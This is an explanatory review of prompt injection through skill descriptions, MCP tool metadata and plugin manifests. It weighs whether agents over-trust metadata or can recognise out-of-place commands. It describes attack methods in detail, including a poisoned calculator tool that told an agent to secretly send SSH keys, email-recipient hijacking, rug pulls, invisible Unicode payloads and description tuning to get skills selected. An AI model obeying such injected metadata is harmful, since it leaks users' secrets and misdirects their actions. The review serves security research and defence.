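# Prompt injection through skill and plugin metadata, and whether agents detect it

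## How skills, plugins and tool descriptions reach the model

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts commands in text the model will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user or the developer. The short name and description of a skill, plugin or tool can carry such commands. The model needs these descriptions to determine what it can do, and strangers write many of these add-ons. Researchers disagree about how readily a model follows such commands and whether it detects them. Both depend on which text the model receives, when, and from whom.

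### What an agent reads

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. The program offers the model a set of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and returns the result. The model uses the result to choose the next step, and the process repeats until the task is complete. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write and edit software, work this way.

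The model's only input at each step is its context, all the text that the program passes to it. Engineers measure context in tokens, pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. A typical context starts with descriptions of the available tools and a system prompt, in which the product's developer sets out the agent's job and rules. The user's request comes next, followed by the text that accumulates during the work, such as tool outputs, file contents and web pages.

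Markers separate the parts of a model's input, and developers train models to rank some sources of instructions above others, but the model still processes everything as one stretch of text. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skill files, which have only one channel, with well-built database queries, which send the command and the values through separate channels so that a value can never turn into a command.

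### How a skill loads

A skill is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. According to Li and colleagues, several dozen products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex. Community marketplaces host hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major ones require no security review before publication.

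The main file in the folder is SKILL.md. It begins with a few lines of metadata, the name and description by which the skill presents itself, and continues with the body, which holds the full instructions. A harmless skill for editing presentations might look like this:

```
---
name: presentation-editing
description: Creates and edits slide decks. Use when the
  user mentions slides, a deck or a .pptx file.
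---
To change a slide, first run scripts/list_slides.py
to see what each slide contains.
For charts, read charts.md before starting.
```

The current Agent Skills *Specification* allows up to 64 characters for a skill's name and 1,024 for its description, which should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. It does not restrict the form of the body.

Skills load in stages. When a session starts, the agent's program searches the skill folders, reads the top of every SKILL.md and copies each name and description into the context. If the user then asks for a new title on slide 3, the model compares the request with the descriptions, selects the presentation skill and opens its SKILL.md. The body of the file enters the context only at this point. The agent follows its instructions, running the script that lists the slides and then changing the title. It never reads charts.md, because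 the request doesn't involve charts.

Agents load only each skill's name and description at startup to save tokens. A name and description take up roughly 100 tokens, while a body may run to 5,000. An agent with 20 skills therefore loads about 2,000 tokens at startup instead of as many as 100,000.

Li and colleagues write the middle step as a function *r*(*q*, *m*), where *q* is the user's request and *m* is the skill's metadata. The function equals 1 if the skill is relevant and 0 if it is not. The model itself, rather than a separate program, decides this by reading the description, so the skill's author writes the text that determines the decision. The developer Willison (2025) reproduced part of Codex's prompt, which includes an instruction to treat the description as the main signal for whether a skill applies.

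An agent can use the scripts in a skill folder without loading them into the context, unlike the folder's other files. The model gets a script's output but may never see its code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a script that extracts form fields from a PDF.

Products vary in the details, and some of the variations matter for security:

- **Where the list goes.** Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, describe names and descriptions as loading into the system prompt, as does Anthropic. Yet a tool definition captured from a Claude Code session, which *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025) reproduces, has the list inside the description of a tool whose job is to open skills. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for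 developers, accepts either place.
- **What the list holds.** Codex adds each skill's file path, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*. Claude Code cuts the listed text at 1,536 characters, and it leaves a skill out altogether if the author has reserved it for the user to start by hand. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* documents both rules.
- **How long the body stays.** In Claude Code the body enters the conversation as a message and remains there for later requests. When the conversation grows too long and the program summarises it, the program attaches the first 5,000 tokens of recently used skills again.
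- **What runs before the model reads anything.** A Claude Code skill can contain specially marked commands that the program executes while preparing the body. The model receives their output in place of the command. Anthropic turns this off for some skills that arrive by synchronisation from a user's online account.

The last of these breaks the usual order of metadata, then body, then scripts. Such a command can take effect before the model can refuse it.

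### How a tool description arrives

Skills are mostly files on the machine where the agent runs, while tools often come from elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, is a standard that lets outside servers offer tools to an agent. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

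The agent's program, called the client in the protocol, first asks the server for its tools, and the server replies with a definition of each one. In the harmless example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server offers a tool named get_weather. The tool is described as getting current weather information for a location, and its single parameter as a city name or zip code. The client places these definitions in the model's context.

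The second part begins when the user asks about the weather in New York. The model selects get_weather and fills in the location, the client sends the call to the server, and the server returns a short text with the temperature and conditions. The client passes this text to the model.

The server's owner supplies both the tool description and the tool's output. The description tells the model what the tool does and when to call it. It reaches the model with the notes on parameters before any call, even if the model never uses the tool, while the output arrives only after a call. A user who connects a weather server and then works on spreadsheets all afternoon may still have the weather tool's description in the context throughout.

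The text can also change after the user has connected the server. When a server changes its list of tools, a client that has subscribed to such changes receives a notice and fetches the list again. The July 2026 version of the protocol lets a server state how long a client may keep a copy of the list, which is five minutes in the weather example. Such changes aren't suspicious in themselves, since software gets updated, but the model may later read a different description from the one the user inspected.

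Descriptions written for a model predate both formats. OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in 2023 to connect it to outside services, and shut the system down in April 2024. Each plugin had a manifest, a small file with one description for people and another for the model. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them, and each plugin's code ran on its provider's servers. Li and colleagues rate these plugins as well protected in how they separate instructions from data, because a plugin could perform only the operations it had declared. That rating seems too high, because the manifest also had a free-text field addressed to the model.

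The word "plugin" has since changed meaning. In Anthropic's *Skills overview*, a plugin is a package of skills, connections to outside services, typed commands and helper agents, so installing one can add several descriptions to the context at once.

### Injection, payload, surface and success rate

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants commands in material the agent reads, without changing the user's request. The planted command is called the payload, and the place where it enters the context is called the surface. When the surface is a tool's metadata, the attack is called tool poisoning, which the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025.

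The surfaces differ in who writes them and when the model sees them:

| Surface | Who writes it | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Skill name and description | The skill's author | Usually at the start of a session |
| Tool description and parameter notes | The server's owner | After the client lists the tools, before any call |
| Skill body | The skill's author | When the agent opens the skill |
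| Other files in a skill | The skill's author | When the agent reads them, if it does |
| Tool output | The server's owner, or whoever wrote the data it returns | After a call |
| Web pages, emails, README files | Anyone | When the agent fetches or opens them |

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the payload. Suppose a researcher hides a payload in the body of the presentation skill and gives an agent the same editing task 50 times. If the agent carries out the payload in 12 runs, the attack success rate is 24 percent.

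The agent did not necessarily detect the attack in the other 38 runs. Suppose that in 10 of them it edited the slides without opening the skill, so it never saw the payload. In the remaining 28, it read the payload and did not comply, but it warned the user in only 7 and finished the slides without comment in 21. Those 21 runs are hard to interpret because the agent may have recognized the command as malicious, judged it irrelevant to slides, or lost track of it in a long file.

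Whether the agent read the command, whether it carried the command out, and whether it recognised the command as an attack are three separate questions. The researcher can answer the first from a log of what entered the context, and the second from the agent's actions and their effects. The third is harder because the evidence is mostly what the model writes, so the question remains open if the model writes nothing.

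An attack can succeed more often on one surface than on another simply because the agent reads that surface more often. In a hypothetical test of 50 runs, the agent reads a payload in the skill's body in 40 runs and complies in 12. The attack therefore succeeds in 24 percent of all runs, and in 30 percent of the runs in which the agent reads the payload. If the researcher moves the same payload into the skill's description, the agent reads it in all 50 runs. At the same 30 percent compliance rate, 15 attacks succeed, so the overall success rate rises from 24 to 30 percent even though the agent trusts the description no more than the body.

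An agent can also carry out an attack without reading the harmful code. Schmotz and colleagues added a line to Anthropic's presentation skill that told the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script sent the presentation to an outside server. Claude Code ran it and told the user it had made a backup. The model saw the instruction to run the script, but running a script returns only its output, so the model may never have seen the code that uploaded the file. Failing to recognise this attack therefore means something different from failing to recognise an open instruction to send the file to a stranger.

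### What the two specifications require about trust

According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) page on tools, clients must treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are optional labels that mark a tool as, for instance, read-only or destructive. They are separate from the tool's description, which the warning does not mention.

A dishonest server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. According to a March 2026 post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a label it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

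Hosmer's remedy is workable for annotations because a client can do without them. It can assume the worst and ask the user before every call, and the protocol's default values already tend toward that assumption. A client that withheld descriptions, however, would leave the model to choose tools by little more than their names and parameter lists. The model has to read the description and be guided by it to some extent, even when nobody has established that its writer is honest.

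The Model Context Protocol's other safeguards mostly take effect after the model has read the tool descriptions. The protocol recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. The working draft of its tools page also advises clients to show users what a call will send and to validate results before the model receives them, but it doesn't list checking descriptions before the model reads them. A user who examines each call may still catch an attack, since injected instructions usually need a tool call to have any effect. But the call may be to a legitimate tool that another tool's description has told the agent to misuse. The maintainers' March post adds that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions.

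The Agent Skills specification has no section on trust or security, and its rules for descriptions concern length and usefulness. An experimental field lets a skill list tools that are "pre-approved to run", but Li and colleagues point out that the specification does not require products to enforce it. Claude Code treats the field as permission to use those tools without asking the user, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

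Advice on trust appears in the surrounding documents instead. The Agent Skills developer guide suggests loading skills from a project's own folder only if the user has marked that folder as trusted, because a freshly downloaded project could otherwise add instructions to the context unnoticed. It also recommends protecting skill text from deletion when a conversation grows too long, and letting the agent read a skill's files without asking permission each time. These last two measures are sensible for harmless skills, but they would also help a malicious skill that had passed the trust check.

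In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to treat a skill like software they are installing, and either get it from a trusted source or audit every file in it first. The company also bans XML tags from skill names and descriptions. These angle-bracketed labels often mark off parts of a prompt, so the ban makes it harder to disguise a description as another part of the prompt, but a description can still contain a command in ordinary English.

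The specification's text does not give an active skill the authority of the operator, although Li and colleagues hold that it does. The operator is the party that writes the system prompt, and the model should not drop its instructions merely because a user objects. Li and colleagues' reading fairly describes products that put the list of skills in the system prompt. In the Claude Code session from October 2025, though, the skill's description was in a tool definition, and its body arrived in a message of the kind that normally carries the user's own words.

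## The case that metadata is trusted too much

Some security researchers argue that agents, and the people who install add-ons for them, trust the descriptions of skills and tools far too much. A description is usually in the agent's context before the user asks for anything, often beside the developer's instructions, and it can affect the agent's work even if the agent never uses the skill or tool. The person who approves the add-on often sees only a name or a short summary.

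### A calculator that sent out private files

The best-known demonstration comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025). The company built an MCP server with a tool that added two numbers, and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. The tool also accepted a side note as text. The tool's description instructed the agent to read two private files before using the tool and copy their contents into the side note. One file held Cursor's settings for other MCP servers, which often include passwords. The other was the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers. The description also instructed the agent not to mention the files and to talk about arithmetic instead.

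Cursor read the files and called the tool with their contents in the side note, which sent them to whoever ran the server. It asked the user for permission before making the call, but the dialog simplified the tool and its input, and the SSH key stayed hidden even when the user expanded it. The protocol recommends that a human be able to refuse tool calls, but that safeguard did not help here.

In a second test, the attack worked without the agent using the attacker's tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a malicious server with another tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker's address. The change appeared only in the call itself, which would have looked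 like an ordinary call to a trusted tool to a user checking the log.

Invariant Labs also warned that a server could show a harmless description when the user approves it and substitute a malicious one later, a trick known as a rug pull.

Both tests used a single product, and Invariant Labs reported no success rates. It also recommended its own security tools in the same post. The tests show that a description can take over an agent's use of other tools, but not how often this would work.

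### How often models of 2025 complied

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured the attack on a larger scale in *MCPTox*. They collected 45 real MCP servers with a total of 353 tools, used language models to draft 1,348 test cases, and checked the cases by hand. Each case paired an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. They put the poisoned tool's description in the system prompt alongside those of a real server's tools, gave the model the request, and recorded which tools it tried to call.

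They counted an attack as successful only if the model used one of the legitimate tools to carry out the payload. The poisoned tool itself therefore went unused in every success, as in Invariant Labs' email test. The payloads followed three templates:

| Template | What happens | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking a direct request | The user asks for what the poisoned tool claims to do, and its description sends the agent to a more powerful tool instead | 36.7% |
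| Adding an action to another task | The user asks for something else, and the description demands an extra step first, such as reading a private key | 26.7% |
| Altering another tool's input | The user asks for something else, and the description changes one detail of the call, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that altering an input worked best because the agent still makes the call the user wanted, with a single value changed.

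The tests covered 16 models, four of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Across these 20 settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5 percent. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8 percent, closely followed by DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 34.3 percent, and Qwen3-14b without reasoning had the lowest, at 5.1 percent. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for the agents people use now.

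Within that generation, greater ability often made models more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-32b from 23.7 to 58.5 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

Explicit refusals were rare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3 percent. When an attack failed, the model had usually just done what the user asked. In another 18.9 percent of failures, it tried to call the poisoned tool itself. That would hardly reassure a user, but the researchers scored it as a failure because such a call is easier to notice.

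One result fits less well with the idea that models follow whatever a description contains. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with a label marking the payload as important, the average attack success rate across models rose by only 2 percentage points. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet it fell steeply, from 47.7 to 6.4 percent for payloads that altered another tool's input. The payload was in the same place in both versions, so wording made a large difference for this model at least.

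### The part of a skill that reviewers skim

MCPTox concerns tools, but the same worry applies to skills. Li and colleagues sort the threats to skills into seven categories containing 19 scenarios. Two categories, supply chain compromise and consent abuse, cover how a malicious skill reaches users and gains their approval. Prompt injection, malicious code and data theft cover what the skill can do once it is active. The remaining two cover damage that outlasts the session or spreads to other agents.

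Li and colleagues consider only two of their scenarios open problems: commands planted in SKILL.md, whether in its metadata or its body, and copies of a malicious skill that survive after a marketplace removes it. To tell a planted command from a legitimate one, a reviewer would have to know exactly what the skill is supposed to do, and a description of a few lines is too vague for that.

Li and colleagues also argue that reviewers are likely to focus on the wrong part of a skill, because the body contains the working instructions and the metadata above it looks like a label. A reviewer who studies the body and skims the metadata has, in their words, "inspected the less consequential part of the file". The description can influence the agent as soon as the user installs the skill, whereas the body has no effect until the agent opens it.

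This argument is right about metadata's reach, but less clearly right about its harm. A skill's body can run to thousands of words and direct the agent through a series of scripts, while the specification limits a description to 1,024 characters. An attack can still fit within that limit, since the description in Invariant Labs' first test was about half as long. But the limit also means a person can review 20 descriptions in a few minutes. The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker than the reasoning, because the research Li and colleagues cite specifically on metadata is about descriptions written to get a tool chosen, not to make an agent do harm.

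The description also shapes what users think they are agreeing to. A user who approves a skill based on its description expects only the actions declared there and in its optional fields, but installation makes every action the agent can take available. Li and colleagues call the undeclared actions the consent gap. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated this gap with a skill presented as a GIF converter that downloaded and ran ransomware.

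The approval also carries over to later sessions and later versions of the skill. Some products reduce the risk by restricting which files and network connections an agent can reach, but the specification does not require them to.

Malicious authors do get their skills in front of users. Li and colleagues describe a February 2026 campaign that involved at least 1,184 skills in one large marketplace. But those skills used scripts to steal passwords and other credentials, so the campaign is better evidence of weak vetting than of misplaced trust in metadata.

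### What the approver sees and what the model reads

Even a reviewer who reads every description can miss a payload if the screen does not show it. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) tested eight ways a malicious MCP server might get a payload to the model. Some put it in a tool's name, description or parameter notes, one used an error message, and one changed the description after the user had approved it.

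One of the eight techniques hid text in the description using Unicode characters that ordinary programs do not display. The description looks normal to a person, but the model receives the hidden text in full.

All eight payloads appeared in the text sent to the model. Four of them, including the invisible one, got past a simple filter that looks for suspicious phrases. A person could have seen every payload except the invisible one in the approval view. The client never asked for approval again, even when the description changed after the user had accepted it. Rashidi got the same results with three independently written server libraries, which suggests that the weakness comes from the protocol rather than one programmer's mistake.

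Rashidi measured only what reached the model, not whether a model would follow the injected instructions. Seven of the eight payloads were visible to anyone shown the complete text. For those seven, a client could remove much of the difference between what the user sees and what the model receives by displaying the whole description, as Invariant Labs had recommended, although the user would still have to read it. Invisible characters need a different remedy, such as removing them or marking them on the screen.

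Some models do act on text of this kind. *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, lists Gemini, Claude and Grok among the models known to interpret these invisible characters as instructions, and demonstrates the technique on a real skill from OpenAI. Concealment has also spread beyond demonstrations. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal analysed 35,878 submitted skills and reported its findings on concealment in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). That figure counts every skill analysed, so it doesn't measure how common hidden instructions are.

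### How a description gets a skill chosen

A dishonest description can also help an attacker by making the agent more likely to choose the attacker's skill, even if the description contains no harmful command.

Often, a marketplace first searches its skills and returns the best matches for the request, and the agent then picks from that list. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested these two steps separately, using 100 skills from the ClawHub marketplace.

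Marketplaces commonly rank skills with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that a search can find the skills whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Saha and colleagues added about 20 tokens to the end of each SKILL.md, chosen to bring the file closer to a likely query. With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86 percent of cases. Ranked against 20 leading skills in its category, it made the top ten in 80 percent of cases and the top three in 56 percent. Chance alone would put a skill in the top ten about half the time but in the top three only about 15 percent of the time, so the top-three result is more impressive.

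Saha and colleagues also tried a ranking formula modelled on ClawHub's, which gives credit for downloads, but it offered limited protection. An altered skill with an average number of downloads beat the baseline in 74 percent of cases. Against newly published skills, altered versions with no downloads won 94 percent of the time at launch and 40 percent an hour later.

These ranking results concern SKILL.md as a whole, since the added text sat at the end of the file. In the second experiment, which isolated the description, Saha and colleagues gave an agent two copies of the same skill, one with an extra sentence in its description. The sentence was an exaggeration of what the skill could do, an appeal to use it, or a claim that it was well maintained or trustworthy. Across four models, including GPT-5, the agent chose the embellished copy in 77.6 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent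 expected if the extra sentence had no effect. Exaggerations and appeals to use the skill were the most effective.

The two copies did the same thing, so the agent had little besides their descriptions to base its choice on. A person might also choose the better-described of two identical products. The experiment shows that agents respond to unsupported claims, but it doesn't measure how often a boastful description would lead them to choose the worse skill.

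Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCascade*, combined the two steps and changed only metadata. They had a language model rewrite a skill's metadata repeatedly, testing each version against equivalent skills and using its losses to improve the next. An attempt succeeded only if the skill appeared in the search results and the agent then selected it. This happened in 74 percent of attempts on average, across four skill collections and two agents. With defences in place, the average was still 63 percent, although one scanner reduced the rate to about 38 percent for skills from ClawHub.

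These percentages are not comparable with those from MCPTox, because Wen and colleagues studied only which skills agents selected, not any harm that followed. Agents are meant to choose skills by their descriptions, so an agent that does so is working as intended. The danger is that selecting a skill loads the rest of it into the context. If the body contains a payload, a persuasive description means the agent will read it in more runs.

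### Does the place itself matter?

The wider reach of metadata would lead to more successful attacks even if agents trusted it no more than any other text. Showing that agents trust metadata too much also requires evidence that putting a command in a description makes an agent that reads it more likely to carry it out.

One reason to expect this is that many products put descriptions in the system prompt, which models give high priority as a source of instructions. Another is that rules about using a tool normally appear in its description. A demand to read a certain file before adding two numbers is odd anywhere, but it looks more like a technical requirement in a tool's documentation than in an email from a stranger.

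One of Wang and colleagues' own experiments counts against the view that agents trust metadata too much. They moved payloads from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that plants commands in tool outputs, into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b, these payloads succeeded in 0.1 percent of cases with reasoning on and in none with it off. The payloads written for MCPTox succeeded in 41.8 percent with reasoning on and 14.0 percent with it off.

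Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a tool's output is the latest thing the model has read, while a description is one of many that have been in the context from the start. The second is that the borrowed payloads only stated an action, whereas those in MCPTox also specified when to perform it and why.

Putting the borrowed commands in a description was clearly not enough to make them work. But they were written for use elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues did not try their own payloads in tool outputs, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of placement from that of wording. A fair test would put the same command in metadata and in tool outputs, and count only the runs in which the agent had read it. The case that metadata is trusted too much depends on agents still following the command more often when it is in the metadata.

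## The case that a capable agent recognises a command that does not belong

Developers who train models to resist prompt injection are more hopeful. They argue that a well-trained model considers whether a command comes from a source with authority over it and whether the command serves the user's task, and declines commands that don't fit. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email, and the email tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The sender has no authority over the agent, and summarising one message doesn't involve forwarding the others, so the agent would write the summary and forward nothing.

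On this view, the high attack success rates in MCPTox reflect how developers trained the models of 2025 and earlier, and better training should lower them. But the view assumes that an agent can do two separate things, rank sources by authority and compare a command with its task. Either ability should be enough to detect a payload in an email. If the payload is in a tool description, it may sit beside the developer's own instructions, and then the agent can detect it only by comparing the command with the task.

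### How a model learns whose instructions count

Training a model to rank its sources began at OpenAI with *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). In that paper, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine. They proposed that models instead give the developer's system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs such as search results.

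A model should follow even a low-ranked command if it is compatible with the model's job. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, the chatbot should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when the user orders it to sell a car for one dollar. Wallace and colleagues call the first kind of command aligned and the second misaligned. They also count commands unrelated to the job as misaligned, such as asking the car seller about the equations of fluid flow. The model should ignore misaligned commands when it can, and refuse when it has no other way to proceed.

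Training needs examples of both aligned and misaligned commands. To make the aligned ones, Wallace and colleagues had a language model write a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. They put the parts at different levels, perhaps the poem in the system message and the language in the user's message, and trained a model to answer as if the whole request were in the system message.

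For misaligned commands, the target was usually the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the command. The examples of indirect injection took three steps:

1. The researchers started with an existing example in which a model browses the web and answers a question correctly.
2. A second model, acting as the attacker, added a command to the search results. Reinforcement learning rewarded this attacker whenever its text misled the original model.
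3. The model in training received the altered results, with the original correct answer as its target.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the examples, first to reproduce the target answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer. The target answer in the browsing examples contains no warning about the attack, so this part of the training teaches the model to continue its task but not to report the attack.

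The new model was up to 63 percent more robust than a similar model trained without these examples. The gain was up to 34 percent on types of attack deliberately left out of its training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system message without special training worked much less well. On most tests, the trained model still followed harmless lower-level instructions almost as often as before. It did worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to be hard cases, one made up of requests that looked like attacks.

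The paper assumes that only the application's developer can write the system message, which also lists the available tools. That was reasonable when the developer also wrote the tool descriptions. But an agent connected to several MCP servers may receive descriptions from several strangers, and if the agent's program puts them in the system message, they get the highest priority.

The second assumption is that every command in browsing results or tool outputs is misaligned. Wallace and colleagues described this as part of their current version, which later work could refine. Applying the assumption to skills would make them useless, because a skill's body consists of instructions the user wants the agent to follow.

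Later work has kept the basic ranking. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that current methods assign trust by the role of a message, such as system, user or tool, and fix those roles during training. If one system message contains 20 descriptions by 20 different authors, a model trained this way has no separate rank for each.

Developers can also train models to resist commands that falsely claim higher authority. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset for the most advanced models, includes an attack that presents its text as system instructions with increasingly high priority numbers. A model can learn to distrust these labels because the text appears where system instructions don't belong. A poisoned tool description may not need a false label, since the agent's own program has put it in a trusted place.

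### Where the published rules put descriptions and skills

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the rules OpenAI wants its models to follow, has five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them. Below them are system rules from OpenAI, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless someone with authority grants it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still puts this chain of command at the core of the Spec.

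Tool descriptions reach the model in a system or developer message, according to the Model Spec's definitions. An instruction in plain text takes on the authority of the message that contains it, so an injected instruction in a plain-text description would outrank the user's. But OpenAI also tells its models to treat text in structured formats such as JSON and YAML as untrusted data, whatever message it appears in. MCP servers send their tool definitions as JSON, and the metadata at the top of a SKILL.md file is YAML. Read literally, the rules could give the same description a developer's authority or none, depending on how the agent's program formats it. None of the five authority levels is specifically for descriptions written by third parties.

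The body of a skill raises a different problem because the user can give it authority without saying so. If the agent opens SKILL.md with a file-reading tool, the body arrives as a tool output and has no authority by default. When a user asks a coding agent to build a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to act on relevant instructions in the project's README and in its AGENTS files, which developers write for agents. OpenAI's guidance on this doesn't mention skills, but a user who tells an agent to use a skill gives the skill authority in much the same way.

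This is a considerable change from the 2024 training, which taught the model never to follow a command it encountered through a tool. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the clarification to October 2025. The notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no further changes to the chain of command except unspecified small edits.

Once a tool output can have some authority, its rank no longer settles whether the model should obey it. OpenAI asks the model to use judgement:

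| The instruction in the tool output | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Clearly unrelated to the task | Ignore it |
| Clearly intended by the user, and low in risk | Follow it |
| Possibly intended, but with possible serious side effects | Ask the user |
| Anything else | Make a best guess, and state the uncertainty prominently in the final answer |

The model should also consider where it found the text. An AGENTS file in the project's own folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the user's downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

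One of OpenAI's examples resembles a malicious skill. A user tells the agent to follow the security procedures on a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to the page, among ordinary advice, to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. Because the user told the agent to follow this page, the agent cannot detect the attack from the source of the instructions. It should notice that they weaken security, which an IT department is unlikely to want, and ask the user before doing anything.

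The same reasoning could protect a user from Invariant Labs' calculator, since reading a private key has nothing to do with addition. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should take special care when an instruction seems unrelated to what the user wants or its origin is unclear, and should lean towards asking before it takes a step with serious consequences. A model that followed these rules could therefore catch a poisoned description despite the description's high rank.

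To compare how different companies rank text, *When Context Gets Root* (2026) sorts the message types in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs into three levels. System instructions are at the top, ordinary content in a user's message is in the middle, and tool results are at the bottom, even when the API puts them inside a user's message. This classification is the paper's own, not a rule the companies issued.

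Applying this ranking to Claude Code gives an odd result, because the same text by the same author can rank differently depending on how it reaches the agent. The skill body in the October 2025 session came in a user message, so it would rank with the user's own requests. If an agent opened the same file with a file-reading tool, the body would rank at the bottom.

### What developers report about their own models

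When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card reporting its safety tests, which show how the model behaves rather than what the rules require. The results for OpenAI's models have improved quickly.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that when GPT-Red acted as a user trying to override higher-ranking instructions, about 0.05 percent of its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, and 3.32 and 2.94 percent of the time against Terra and Luna, the two other models in the family.

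The next flagship did better still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, which means that about one attack in 480 succeeded, down from one in 27. Resistance to attacks on the instruction hierarchy reached 99.99 percent. OpenAI also retired two older sets of injection tests, one for connectors and one for search and function calling, because recent models scored too high on them for the results to be informative.

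None of these figures is specifically about metadata. In the GPT-5.6 tests, indirect attacks were in material that reached the model through a tool. TechRepublic lists the routes as emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses, which are different from tool descriptions. For Astra, OpenAI describes the indirect attacks as malicious instructions in third-party content. A stranger's tool description would fit that phrase, but the account of the test doesn't include tool descriptions or skills among the places where GPT-Red put its attacks.

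OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, and a model may resist the kind of attacker it was trained against better than an unfamiliar one. To address this in its tests of jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden help from a model), OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It describes no such split for the injection figures.

Anthropic's published summaries are less specific. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model resists prompt injection better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. The card for Claude Opus 5 lists prompt injection among Anthropic's tests of the model as an agent. These statements don't specify where the injected commands were placed, so they cannot show that either model resists poisoned metadata.

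Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure family of models so far. That compares the models only with earlier Gemini models, so it doesn't show how secure they are relative to other companies' models. When outside researchers tested a later Gemini model and its competitors with the same attacks, the Gemini model did badly.

### Eight agents and one set of payloads

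In the outside test, *Where You Inject Matters* (October 2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues gave eight agents long tasks in three settings and planted payloads in material the agents would read along the way. The coding payloads were in documentation, program code and data files. The workflow payloads were in team messages, comments on code, wiki pages and work tickets. In the third setting, which the researchers call tool use, the payloads were in places such as web pages, reviews, emails and calendar entries.

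There were 24 harmful goals across the three settings, from copying a system file to transferring money. The researchers kept the payload for each goal the same while they varied its location and the agent. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the payload. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model behind the agent | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
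| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 65.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 43.6 |

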